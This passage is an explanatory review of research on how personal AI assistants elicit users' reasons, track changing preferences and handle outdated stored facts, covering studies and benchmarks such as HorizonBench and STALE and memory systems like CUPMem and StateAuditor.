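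- Multiple choice. The chatbot asked the same three topic questions but supplied lists of answers, such as the weather, how often the user sees the other people involved, or self-respect.

The chatbot then inserted the answers into a written recap. Participants rated how accurately and completely the recap captured their reasons, and how satisfying and natural the conversation had been. They also answered questions about whether they felt shame, guilt, authentic pride (the kind associated with accomplishment and effort) or hubristic pride.

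| Average rating | Why-questions | Topic questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Hubristic pride (1–5) | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Accuracy of recap (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of recap (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |

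Chen and colleagues expected the why-questions to produce more self-conscious emotion, since people might hear them as judgmental. Shame and guilt were slightly higher among participants asked why-questions, but the differences weren't statistically significant. A participant's general tendency to feel shame predicted both emotions, but the type of question didn't. Participants asked why-questions did feel less authentic pride than those asked topic questions (p < .05), perhaps because they felt the chatbot was questioning whether their goal was worthwhile.

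The study can't show whether asking is emotionally harmless, because Chen and colleagues measured these emotions only after the conversation, and every group had a conversation. A guilt rating near the middle of the scale might come from the chatbot or from having just described three ways to fail at a diet. Separating the two would require a comparison group that described the same situations but wasn't then asked about them.

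The clearest difference was that participants rated the recap from multiple-choice questions about 0.4 points less complete than the recap from topic questions (p < .01). Accuracy hardly differed between the groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the general open questions lowered completeness, but their results show no such effect.

The why-questions also led to a worse dialogue experience, but only among people with degrees, who rated it 4.02 with why-questions and 4.42 with topic questions. People with a high-school education rated it higher with why-questions (4.43) than with topic questions (4.25). Chen and colleagues suggest that terms like "contextual aspects" may be harder to interpret without higher education. That is plausible, but only 17 people with a high-school education answered the why-questions, so it needs a larger test.

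Participants who were less motivated to reach their goal also rated the conversation lower and its recap less complete. This could be a problem in practice, because when someone loses interest in a goal, the agent's model of them needs revising.

### What the agent gets for its questions

Open questions let people give reasons that the designers didn't anticipate, but many of the answers aren't useful to the agent. Chen and colleagues read every typed answer and checked whether it added anything new. For the why-questions, 83% of answers to the opening question did, compared with 27% of answers to the final "Why is that?", either because people had run out of reasons or were tired of being asked.

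The why-questions were meant to lead people to their values. Of the people who reached the final question, 27% gave a new answer, and 29% of those answers mentioned a value, so only about 8% of the people who reached the question supplied a new value. Asking directly for personal values worked roughly twice as well, at about 15%. The direct question about social aspects drew a new and relevant answer from about 39%.

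About 15% of responses to the why-questions explained why the person had set the goal rather than why they might fall short of it. An agent that recorded such an answer as a reason for skipping the gym would make its user model worse.

Multiple choice avoids this problem because every answer fits a category, but the answer may still be false. One participant, whose difficulty was going to the gym while ill, chose "contact frequency" as a contributing factor. The agent has no particular reason to doubt that choice, though it would look like a misunderstanding if the participant had typed it.

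Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking guiding questions with listed options, then letting users answer in their own words. Chen suggests in the thesis that users could write an original answer or ask for ideas. The combination seems sensible, but neither the experiment nor the thesis tests it.

People often gave explanations outside the three planned topics, such as health problems, work restrictions, obligations, or preferring something else. Chen and colleagues propose collecting stable constraints when the user first sets up the agent, and using later conversations to ask about the particular situation. This would spare the user some questions, but the agent would still need to check the setup answers occasionally, because an injury can heal and a job can change.

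Other answers were too vague to use. From "I don't have time", the agent can't tell what is taking up the time or whether that could be rescheduled. For vague answers, Chen and colleagues propose that the agent ask for details first, then about priorities and outcomes, and only later about values. They base this order on which topics tended to follow each other in the typed answers. Some of the patterns are based on very few people, since only 6% of the new answers to the opening why-question mentioned anything social.

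### When the question itself is misunderstood

An agent can ask politely and still record the wrong information. Berka and colleagues studied this in two studies, with seven and eight visually impaired people in Czechia. A spoken agent asked how they travelled, which parts of a journey they needed help with, and which values each choice promoted or demoted. It arranged the answers in a tree, where going to work might branch into going by bus and going on foot, and going by bus might include buying a ticket.

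They found four levels of misunderstanding:

1. The user doesn't understand the overall structure. Some participants lost track of where they were in the tree, or of how values related to activities.
2. The user doesn't understand the concepts. Asked for values, people named "fear" or the presence of a friend.
3. The user doesn't know how to answer. One participant tried to say that a value was affected "both" ways, which the agent couldn't accept.
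4. The agent doesn't understand the user's words. It heard "on foot" as "on food", and "health" as "house" three times in a row.

Problems at one level often caused problems at the next. One participant answered "both" because they hadn't understood how the agent related values to activities. Berka and colleagues therefore revised the structure and concepts first. For the second study they limited the depth of the tree, asked about "routes" instead of "concretizations" of an activity, and offered a list of seven values, including comfort, independence and safety. Average usability rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, which is only marginally acceptable. The participants, the language and the method of transcription also changed between the studies, so the improvement can't be credited to any one revision.

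Better language technology should help with misheard words and rigid answer formats, but it will help less if the user doesn't know what the agent means by a value. Berka and colleagues also expect confusion about structure and concepts to persist across different agents that use this type of user model.

The agent repeated answers back for confirmation, which caught some errors. For example, it rejected "well maybe" as a travel activity after the user declined to confirm it. But some participants confirmed wrong entries, either because they hadn't noticed the error or because they couldn't be bothered to correct it. The checking was also slow, and probably contributed to the poor usability scores in the first study. A false entry that the user has confirmed is worse than an ordinary guess, because any later check of the record will show that the user agreed to it. This is a problem for a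 design that makes the user the final authority on whether the agent's model fits them.

### Turning answers into a model

The diabetes prototype in Chen's thesis, introduced in the previous section, shows how an agent could store a user's answer. Each entry in its knowledge graph has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Pedro–like–walking for a user called Pedro. The software can combine entries to record, for example, that Pedro's tiredness affects whether he exercises, and it can also store the context of the conversation. The same graph also holds his blood sugar, weight, values, appointments and doctor's recommendations.

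Chen describes the graph as continuously updated, and the system as able to resolve conflicting data. The description of the prototype doesn't include a rule for deciding when a new remark replaces an old one. If Pedro later says that he is sick of walking, the stored context of the remark might help, but the agent would still have to ask whether he means this week or for good, or guess. (The logical operations in the previous section take over once that is settled.)

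Some of the meaning may also be lost when a conversation becomes a set of entries. In another experiment in the thesis, people playing a lifestyle coach read a user's explanation as the original dialogue, a structured list or an interactive chart. Those who read the dialogue answered factual questions about it most accurately, although average accuracy was at least 90% for every format. The list was faster to use, but 62.5% of those who used it said they would have preferred the dialogue.

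### What a single conversation can't show

Participants in the 2025 experiment described lapses they expected or could imagine, and discussed one of them in a single conversation. The chatbot had not given them any advice, so nobody had ignored its advice. Conversations about real lapses may be less pleasant. Participants who found their own situation more realistic rated the dialogue somewhat lower, and Chen expects people to react more strongly when the consequences are real.

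A larger gap is that the thesis doesn't measure fatigue, learning or changes in attitude as the agent repeats its question. A user who finds the question mildly tiresome at first might find it intolerable by the tenth missed run, or might get used to it after seeing the advice improve. The thesis also can't show whether an agent would notice that an explanation from March no longer applies in June.

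Participants rated the accuracy of a recap assembled from their own answers, so the high score of about 4 out of 5 shows mainly that they recognised what they had told the chatbot, not that they had given the real reason. Someone who blames a busy week for skipping the gym, but in fact feels self-conscious there, could honestly rate the recap as accurate. Chen and colleagues tie their questions to specific situations because, they note, direct questions about values can produce hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour. Much of that problem remains when the situations are imagined.

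An agent can test a stated reason by acting on it. If John blames the rain, the agent can suggest an indoor workout on the next wet day and see whether he does it. None of these experiments did this, so they don't show whether asking leads to better advice. Chen acknowledges that the research assumes it does, and that more acceptable advice will change behaviour. Testing this would require an agent that gives advice for months, asks only some of its users why they didn't follow it, and compares how often each group accepts the next suggestion.

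## How often preferences change, and whether assistants notice

Once John has told his agent why he skips his runs, the agent has to decide how long to rely on his explanation. That depends on how often people's preferences change and whether the agent can recognise an unannounced change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied both questions by surveying people for three months and building a test in which language models have to work out what a simulated user wants now.

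### Three months of ratings

The 160 participants answered seven surveys over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart, and gave 83,024 ratings in all. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. These ranged from everyday matters, such as spicy food, crowds and hard exercise, to broader ones, such as competition and making sacrifices to help others. Participants also described a new event they expected in the next two weeks, chose six preferences relevant to it, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again.

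Li and colleagues wanted to know how often several preferences move a long way at once. They counted an event if two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard. A lower threshold gives a very different figure:

| Minimum change in a rating | Events after which two to five of six ratings changed that much | Average number of ratings that changed in those events |
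|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

On the three-point measure, preferences look fairly stable. The shifts involved only about 8% of all the ratings linked to an event, leaving out events after which only one rating or all six moved. Still, someone who had an event every two weeks could expect about two of these shifts in six months, each affecting two or three preferences that an agent might have on record.

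The sample was unusual, with nearly all the participants under 40 and 87% working in data annotation or AI training. They reported on events they had seen coming, which leaves out most redundancies and bereavements. They also chose the preferences that seemed relevant, which probably pushes the rate up.

A more serious gap is that Li and colleagues don't report how often ratings moved this far when nothing in particular had happened. People give different answers on different days because they are tired or in a hurry, so some unknown part of the 17.5% would have occurred anyway. The data could help estimate how much, since they include events that participants planned and then cancelled.

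### Can people see it coming?

If users knew which of their preferences would last, an agent could ask them and set a date for checking again. Participants predicted their own ratings for every two-week interval up to the end of the study. Li and colleagues have released these predictions but don't report how accurate they were. They note that the data could be used to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

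Earlier research gives some grounds for pessimism. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) had people predict how their liking for plain yogurt and short pieces of music would change, then exposed them to both every day for a week. The predictions had little or no correlation with the actual changes. The most common prediction was that they would like the thing less, even among people who ended up liking it more.

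Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that adults of all ages believed they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next. The survey didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't establish which belief is wrong. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students over a year and 203 graduating students over four months. Both groups underestimated how much their personality and values would change, and the second group also underestimated the change in their quiz scores. The average error was fairly large (a standardised difference of 0.72), and people were especially bad at foreseeing changes for the worse.

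Some of that error may come from imprecise ratings. Two imprecise ratings a year apart will differ even if the person hasn't changed, which inflates the measured change but not the predicted one. The underestimate appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire, which people answered more consistently on retesting than the five-item one that did show the underestimate.

People misjudge change in others too. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents ranked personality traits among the least changeable, but data from nearly 167,000 people showed that these traits change about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. None of this research measures forecasts of the ordinary preferences that a personal agent stores over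 months, but a user's assurance that a preference is settled is probably weak evidence that it will last, so an agent also needs to look for signs of change.

### A test with a known answer

Logs of real conversations don't reveal what the user wanted at each moment, so they provide no correct answers to check an assistant against. Li and colleagues therefore decide the preferences first and generate the conversations from them. Their software records each simulated user's character, friends, past events and preferences, and links preferences that tend to change together. A change of diet, for example, affects the choice of restaurants, which affects plans with friends. Three language models each wrote conversations for 120 users. A typical user's history covers six months of chats with an assistant and runs to about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a 400-page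 book.

From time to time, a life event changes several preferences at once. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes reveal them. The test comes when the user next asks for something on which the preference bears. A model reads the history and chooses among five possible replies, each written to suit a different preference. One suits the user's current preference and, if there has been a change, another usually suits the old one. Of the 4,245 questions, 2,484 concern a changed preference and 1,761 concern one that stayed the same. (Another benchmark, STALE, applies a similar idea to facts and routines as well as preferences.)

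One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional Asian restaurant in Philadelphia. Her question develops over several months:

1. In September she has just been through a breakup and wants someone to listen without lecturing. The assistant offers calm imagery and stories, and she asks for more of them. Her record now lists storytelling as the structure she likes in a reply.
2. In October there is a fire at the restaurant and the community helps to rebuild it. In November she wins a heritage award. These events change the tone and pace that she prefers.
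3. Later in November she announces that she is running for city council. Her record changes from storytelling to a step-by-step action plan.
4. On 4 December, the day before a live radio debate about rezoning her block, she is nervous and asks for a "confidence jolt".

The reply that suits her old preference asks her to imagine a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn. The correct reply gives her three steps: an opening line, an example with a housing figure, and a closing compromise. The other three replies ask reflective questions, offer quick tips, or suggest that she pause and breathe.

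A model with perfect recall of September has good reason to choose the story. To choose the plan, it has to infer that someone who has gone into politics now wants practical steps when she is nervous. That inference is plausible but far from certain, since many politicians like stories, and quick tips would also suit someone who has asked for a jolt.

The replies themselves can be unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, the supposedly correct reply to Mei Ling compared her to the Liberty Bell and contained no steps. Li and colleagues later used two newer models to classify 5,000 replies, one at a time, by the preference each expressed. Both models' answers matched the intended preference about 82% of the time, so a fair number of replies may not express the preference they were meant to.

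### Mostly wrong, and slightly more so after a change

Li and colleagues tested 25 models, none of them among today's strongest. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. The models averaged 26.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing, and ten did worse than guessing.

Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time. Picking at random among the four wrong options would give 25%.

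These gaps are small compared with the overall error rate. The average model gets about 75 out of 100 questions about changed preferences wrong. It chooses the old preference in about 22 of those errors. If its errors were random, it would do so in about 19, so a bias toward the old preference explains roughly three of the 75 errors. On preferences that never changed, the average model gets about 72 out of 100 questions wrong.

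Even this tendency toward the old preference is mostly confined to the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where 38.2% of wrong answers reflected the old preference. The share was 25.7% for conversations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash, about what chance would produce. Li and colleagues also rewrote conversations to change how users expressed their preferences. The share was 49.7% when users were more open and 58.8% when they were more indirect, but only the o3 conversations were rewritten, where the tendency was already strongest. The small drop in accuracy is more consistent, at between 2.5 and 2.9 points for all three writers.

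Forgetting over a long history doesn't seem to explain the drop either. In a version where the relevant preference had come up within the past two weeks, the gap between changed and unchanged preferences widened to 5.7 points. That version had only 233 questions about changed preferences, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The scores below 20% need a different explanation, most likely the way Li and colleagues selected their questions. They kept a question only if five models all answered it wrongly without the full history, which eliminated about nine-tenths of the candidates. This ensures that the history matters, but it also favours questions where the most natural-looking reply is wrong. A model that makes little use of the history and picks that reply will therefore do worse than one that guesses at random.

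Eight of the ten models score below 20% even on unchanged preferences, where there is no old preference to choose. This counts against the explanation in the earlier version of the paper, which attributed the low scores to the attraction of the old preference. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, the average rose to 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%, while the gap after a change stayed at 2.5 points. The headline score of 52.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would satisfy a real user. Comparisons between versions of the same question are more informative.

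### One sentence that states the change

Li and colleagues made such a comparison with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model answered the same 200 questions with three different inputs. The first was the full history. The second contained only the relevant conversations, which were those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. The third used the same conversations as the second, but in the one about the life event, the user added a sentence saying that their preference had changed and what it was now.

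| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Supplying only the relevant conversations cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but didn't help either model, so finding the right passages can't have been the main obstacle. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Since everything else stayed the same, this gain is an estimate of how much accuracy the models lose when they have to infer a change instead of reading about it.

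The sentence might also help simply by drawing attention to the right conversation or by sharing words with the correct reply. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities on 195 of the questions. A paraphrase that avoided the words for the new preference still added 16.9 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 6.7 to Gemini 4 Argon's. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra but added 4.6 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The result is therefore convincing for GPT-6 Astra but much less so for Gemini 4 Argon, whose gain may have come largely from having any extra sentence at that point.

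On the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, no better than guessing. Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4%, so a current model can often infer the change from the event alone.

GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the 200 questions wrong even after the user had stated the new preference. Unclear replies may account for some of these errors, but another study found a similar problem. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that models frequently reuse outdated information even when simulated users express each change in conversation.

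### Does running for office imply a taste for plans?

Marking a model wrong is fair only if the life event points to one new preference. Li and colleagues checked this on 60 questions. Three annotators read what the user had said about the event and chose which of five preferences now described that user. The majority agreed with the answer key on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%. When the event was the only evidence, the majority agreed with the key on 83.3% of 36 questions.

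The annotators had an easier task than the models, because Li and colleagues told them which preference was in question and what it used to be. But ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, because the original 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the key.

The agreement shows that people share an expectation about how a political campaign affects someone, not that campaigns have this effect. In the simulation they do, because a language model is instructed to invent an event that would meaningfully change a chosen set of preferences. Real events don't change people as reliably. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* compares four reviews of the research on personality and finds little overlap in the effects they identify. Personality isn't the same as a preference for plans over stories, but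 the survey in *HorizonBench* also suggests caution, since more than four in five events weren't followed by the kind of large shift that Li and colleagues counted. An assistant that treated every promotion or house move as a sign of new tastes would often be wrong.

A friend who wasn't sure could ask Mei Ling whether she wanted a story or a plan. None of the five replies includes this question, so the test can't distinguish a model that fails to detect a possible change from one that accounts for it but rates the old preference as probably still correct. The second behavior might be reasonable for a real assistant, especially one that then checked with the user.

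It is harder to tell how simulated users affect the results. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that synthetic conversations are too similar to one another and that simulated users reveal their preferences too explicitly. If so, real users may be harder to follow. Their benchmark draws on 2,500 real conversations, and they find that even the strongest models reach a ceiling when updating what they have stored about a user. But GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues that called for those updates, which humans then checked, so this part of the benchmark is also partly synthetic.

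### Why similarity search misses life events

The models in these tests had the relevant conversations in front of them. An assistant with years of stored remarks usually has to find them first, and many memory systems do so by similarity. The system converts each stored remark into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's new request. It then retrieves the remarks whose numbers are closest to the request. If M is the set of stored memories and q is the request, the procedure is:

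selected memories = Retrieve(M; q)

answer = LLM(q, selected memories)

The order matters because the language model has broad knowledge of the world but receives only the memories that a much simpler comparison has already selected.

This works well when the user asks about something they once said, but badly when a life event has changed their preferences. In another *HorizonBench* example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct answers built around a framework. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The question resembles her old philosophical conversations much more than news of a promotion, so a similarity search is likely to retrieve her old preference and miss the event that changed it.

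*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 125 tasks in which a personal fact should change the answer to an apparently unrelated request. For example, one user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. Another has a cat and asks about lilies for a centrepiece, although many lilies are poisonous to cats. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long conversation history and tested six memory systems. The systems recalled the fact up to 100% of the time when asked about it directly, but used it correctly in at most 14.4% of the indirect requests. The same language model answered 84.0% correctly when it was given the fact.

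More detailed embeddings helped a little, but even then no memory system retrieved the fact for more than 12% of the indirect requests. Li, Du and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks for having an obvious textual match, so these figures show how the systems perform without such a match, not how common the problem is in everyday use.

*Madeleine* (2026) gives a better idea of which connections are hardest to find. Two ordinary similarity searches missed 11% to 13% of past remarks that had a causal link to the request, but 33% to 43% of those that mattered because of the user's goals or values. In one case, a simulated user takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding and, a month later, gets everyone dancing at an office party. One of the searches ranked the relevant remark 39th. Training a search model on simulated lives reduced the miss rate for remarks related to goals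 or values to between 20% and 24%.

For macarons, retrieving the right remark is enough, because the language model can supply the missing fact that they contain almond flour. When a user has just become chief executive, the model still has to guess how the promotion has changed her tastes, and GPT-6 Astra did badly at such guesses even when the evidence was in its prompt.

The same difficulty limits another remedy, keeping a profile of important facts permanently visible to the model. This raised the score on the allergy-type tasks to 68.8%, but an assistant can only record a changed preference if it notices the change. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant past conversations for the 200 *HorizonBench* questions and write up to 400 words of notes, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. When the models answered from their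 notes instead of the conversations, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58.0% to 42.0% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model leaves the promotion out of its notes, it can't reconsider later whether the promotion matters.

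## Assistants that act on facts about the user that no longer hold

Facts about a user should be easier to keep up to date than preferences, because it is clearer when they change. A broken leg stops someone cycling to work, whereas a promotion may or may not change their taste in conversation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether facts are in fact easier to keep up to date. In its example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day asks an assistant for advice on gear. Months later, the user reports breaking a leg at basketball and asks how to recover, without mentioning the bike. If the user then wants help planning the week's commute, an assistant that remembers the first conversation may well suggest cycling.

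The remark about cycling is now a stale memory, a stored statement about the user that is no longer true. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict because the later remark makes the earlier one false without directly contradicting it.

### How one remark undoes another

An implicit conflict has to meet two conditions:

1. An earlier remark supports a belief about the user, and a later remark, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, makes that belief false.
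2. Nothing the user has said since the earlier remark explicitly denies it, corrects it or marks it as out of date.

"I've given up cycling" would fail the second condition.

Chao and colleagues distinguish two types of conflict between a user's remarks. In a same-attribute conflict (Type I), both remarks concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a knock-on conflict (Type II), a change in one fact makes another out of date, as when a broken leg stops a user's commute. Similarly, a user who keeps two nights a week free for friends might start a night-shift rotation that leaves only one free evening.

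In some of the knock-on conflicts, the later remark makes the earlier one doubtful rather than false. One user remarks that Portland's pace now feels normal to them. Later the same user reports that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors, where it turned up inside a boot. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a long visit to Arizona would explain the scorpion equally well. Although the team reviewed every scenario and rejected those that relied on loose associations, some ambiguous cases remain.

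### Three ways to ask about the same change

STALE contains 400 scenarios, 200 of each type. Language models wrote the remarks and the conversations around them. Each history also includes 48 unrelated conversations, which bring it to about 152,000 tokens. Chao and colleagues filtered these conversations so that only one remark in the whole history reveals the change.

They then test the assistant in three ways. For a commuter with a leg in a cast, the tests are:

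- **A direct question.** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **A loaded request.** Since the user enjoys their daily ride, what scenic route could they take to work tomorrow?
- **An open request.** The user has to be at the office tomorrow morning and wants to know the best way to get there.

A language model marks the answers. It agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall:

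| Model | Conflict | Direct question | Loaded request | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same-attribute | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| | Knock-on | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same-attribute | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| | Knock-on | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same-attribute | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| | Knock-on | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually knew that a same-attribute fact had changed, yet it went along with most requests that assumed it hadn't.

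The loaded requests, however, are the least realistic part of the test. They refer to "the user" in the third person, as if they came from someone who had missed the news. Real users know whether their leg is broken, and one who asks for a cycling route may have recovered. Accepting the premise therefore isn't always foolish, although checking would be wiser. The open requests are closer to everyday use, so the drop from 92% to 71% is probably a better measure of the gap between knowing about a change and acting on it. That drop may still overstate the gap a little, because the automatic marker rejected 7 of the 42 open answers in the sample that people had accepted.

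### Where the change gets lost

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all using the language model GPT-4o-mini. Four scored lower than GPT-4o-mini did without a memory system (8.7%). LightMem scored highest, at 17.8%, and its records show where the process fails.

When a new remark arrives, LightMem looks up similar entries and checks whether any need updating. The outdated entry was among the top three results in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. As a result, the old and new entries nearly always both remained.

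LightMem retrieves 20 entries for each question. These included the new evidence for 77.5% of direct questions and loaded requests, and 67.8% of open requests. Even with that evidence available, the answer was wrong for 56.1% of direct questions, 78.6% of open requests and 99.0% of loaded requests.

In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. The assistant correctly said that the user had moved when asked directly, but it still offered neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. The Seattle entry was first in the search results, and the highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth.

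A search can return an outdated fact even when the change has been stated openly. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 public facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. A similarity search for the current fact returned an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time but kept the outdated one in the results. Of the two language models that read the results, one answered worse when they were sorted than when they were unsorted.

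Deleting the old version would solve this if the system could recognise that both statements concern the same fact. When the system matched exact names, 97.2% of searches returned the current fact first, but this fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Some deployed software has a more basic fault. Graphiti, for example, marks outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks.

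*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a similar problem in Hermes, a personal agent whose stored memories still contained outdated values after 27% to 47% of revisions.

A memory in this state can be worse than none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a simple condition for when this happens. Suppose an agent retrieves an outdated value with probability ξ and follows it with probability η, and let b be the gain in accuracy from memories that are still correct. The agent would do better without its memory if:

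ξη > b

In a simulation where the correct choices reversed partway through, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time after the reversal, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. An agent that deactivated contradicted memories succeeded 95.0% of the time, though it had exact information about which memories concerned the same thing.

### Judging old entries when news arrives

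Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMem to settle conflicts before anyone asks a question. It sorts what it knows about the user into ten areas of life, such as health or transport, each divided into slots such as "current commute mode". When the user mentions a broken leg, CUPMem does the following:

1. It extracts the change and files it under health.
2. It looks for old entries that the change might affect. These include other health entries, entries in areas that a language model expects to be affected (here, transport), and a limited selection from everywhere else.
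3. A language model decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the matter as unknown. "Unknown" is for cases where the old entry is no longer safe to use but nothing has clearly replaced it.
4. When the user asks for something, CUPMem treats only active entries as current. It keeps stale ones as history and rejects a request's assumption if it rests on one of them.

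This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem answered about 90% of direct questions correctly and correctly handled more than 75% of loaded requests, on which almost every other system had failed.

On open requests, CUPMem scored 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for knock-on conflicts, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker model, which probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that CUPMem searches its memory for whatever a request presupposes, and "how should I get to the office?" presupposes very little.

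CUPMem also relies on its fixed list of slots. Chao and colleagues drew up the list separately from the benchmark's topics, but they acknowledge that it limits the range of facts the system can handle. Running CUPMem cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) addresses open requests. A second model can check the claims in a draft answer against the user's history, but a draft seldom states its assumptions. For example, a list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without saying so. When gpt-5.5 checked drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to loaded requests, but in only 38% of answers to open requests.

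Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the opposite direction, from the changed facts to the draft:

1. It retrieves dated remarks from the user's history and lists the previous and current value of each fact.
2. It checks whether the draft fits each current value, even if the draft never mentions that fact.
3. A language model proposes the change that the draft has missed and quotes both the old remark and the new one.
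4. Ordinary code confirms that both quotations come from the stored history and that the new remark is the later of the two.
5. A language model rewrites the draft and briefly acknowledges the change. If the history doesn't settle the matter, it answers and then asks the user to confirm.

With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the score on STALE was 39.5% before any checking, 68.6% with an earlier version of the audit and 73.6% with the full system. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking drafts at all. Steps 3 and 4 added about four points over a version that used the same evidence and the same number of model calls. On open requests, the full system scored 80.5% for same-attribute conflicts and 75.5% for knock-on ones, roughly twice CUPMem's scores, though with stronger models. (Another version reached 87.9%, but it saw all three questions about a scenario together, which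 a real assistant couldn't do.)

The code in step 4 checks only that the user made both remarks in that order and cannot determine whether the later one cancels the earlier one. Sun and He tested it on 290 well-documented pairs in which the later remark did not cancel the earlier one, and the code accepted all of them. StateAuditor also brought no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios, so its success on STALE may not carry over to messier changes. The checking adds about five seconds to each answer.

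### Following the consequences

A change in one fact can affect conclusions several steps removed from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), an agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly when it corrected a fact but kept a conclusion it had drawn from the old version, and 99.6% when it also removed the conclusion.

StateGraph, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, records which entries depend on which. In one of their cases, an order is addressed to 12 Elm Street. The courier's label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate uses the label, and an email waiting to be sent to Lena uses the estimate. A gift note is also on record. The user then asks for the parcel to go to 88 Oak Avenue.

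1. StateGraph marks the old address stale and stores the new one.
2. It looks for entries that might depend on each other, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because".
3. For each pair, it asks a language model whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If not, the dependency is strict. If the first entry lends some support but the second could stand without it, the dependency is weak. If the second is unaffected, there is no dependency.
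4. It follows the strict dependencies from the address to the label, the estimate and the email, and marks each one stale unless separate evidence supports it. An entry with only a weak dependency becomes uncertain, and the search goes no further along that path.
5. When the user asks to tell Lena that the parcel will arrive on Thursday at the old address, StateGraph blocks the email and calls for a new plan. The gift note stays as it was.

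The exercise planner that Wolff and colleagues designed also withdraws conclusions when their support disappears, but someone has to write its rules by hand. StateGraph has to recover the connections from conversation, and its candidate search found only 62.5% of them.

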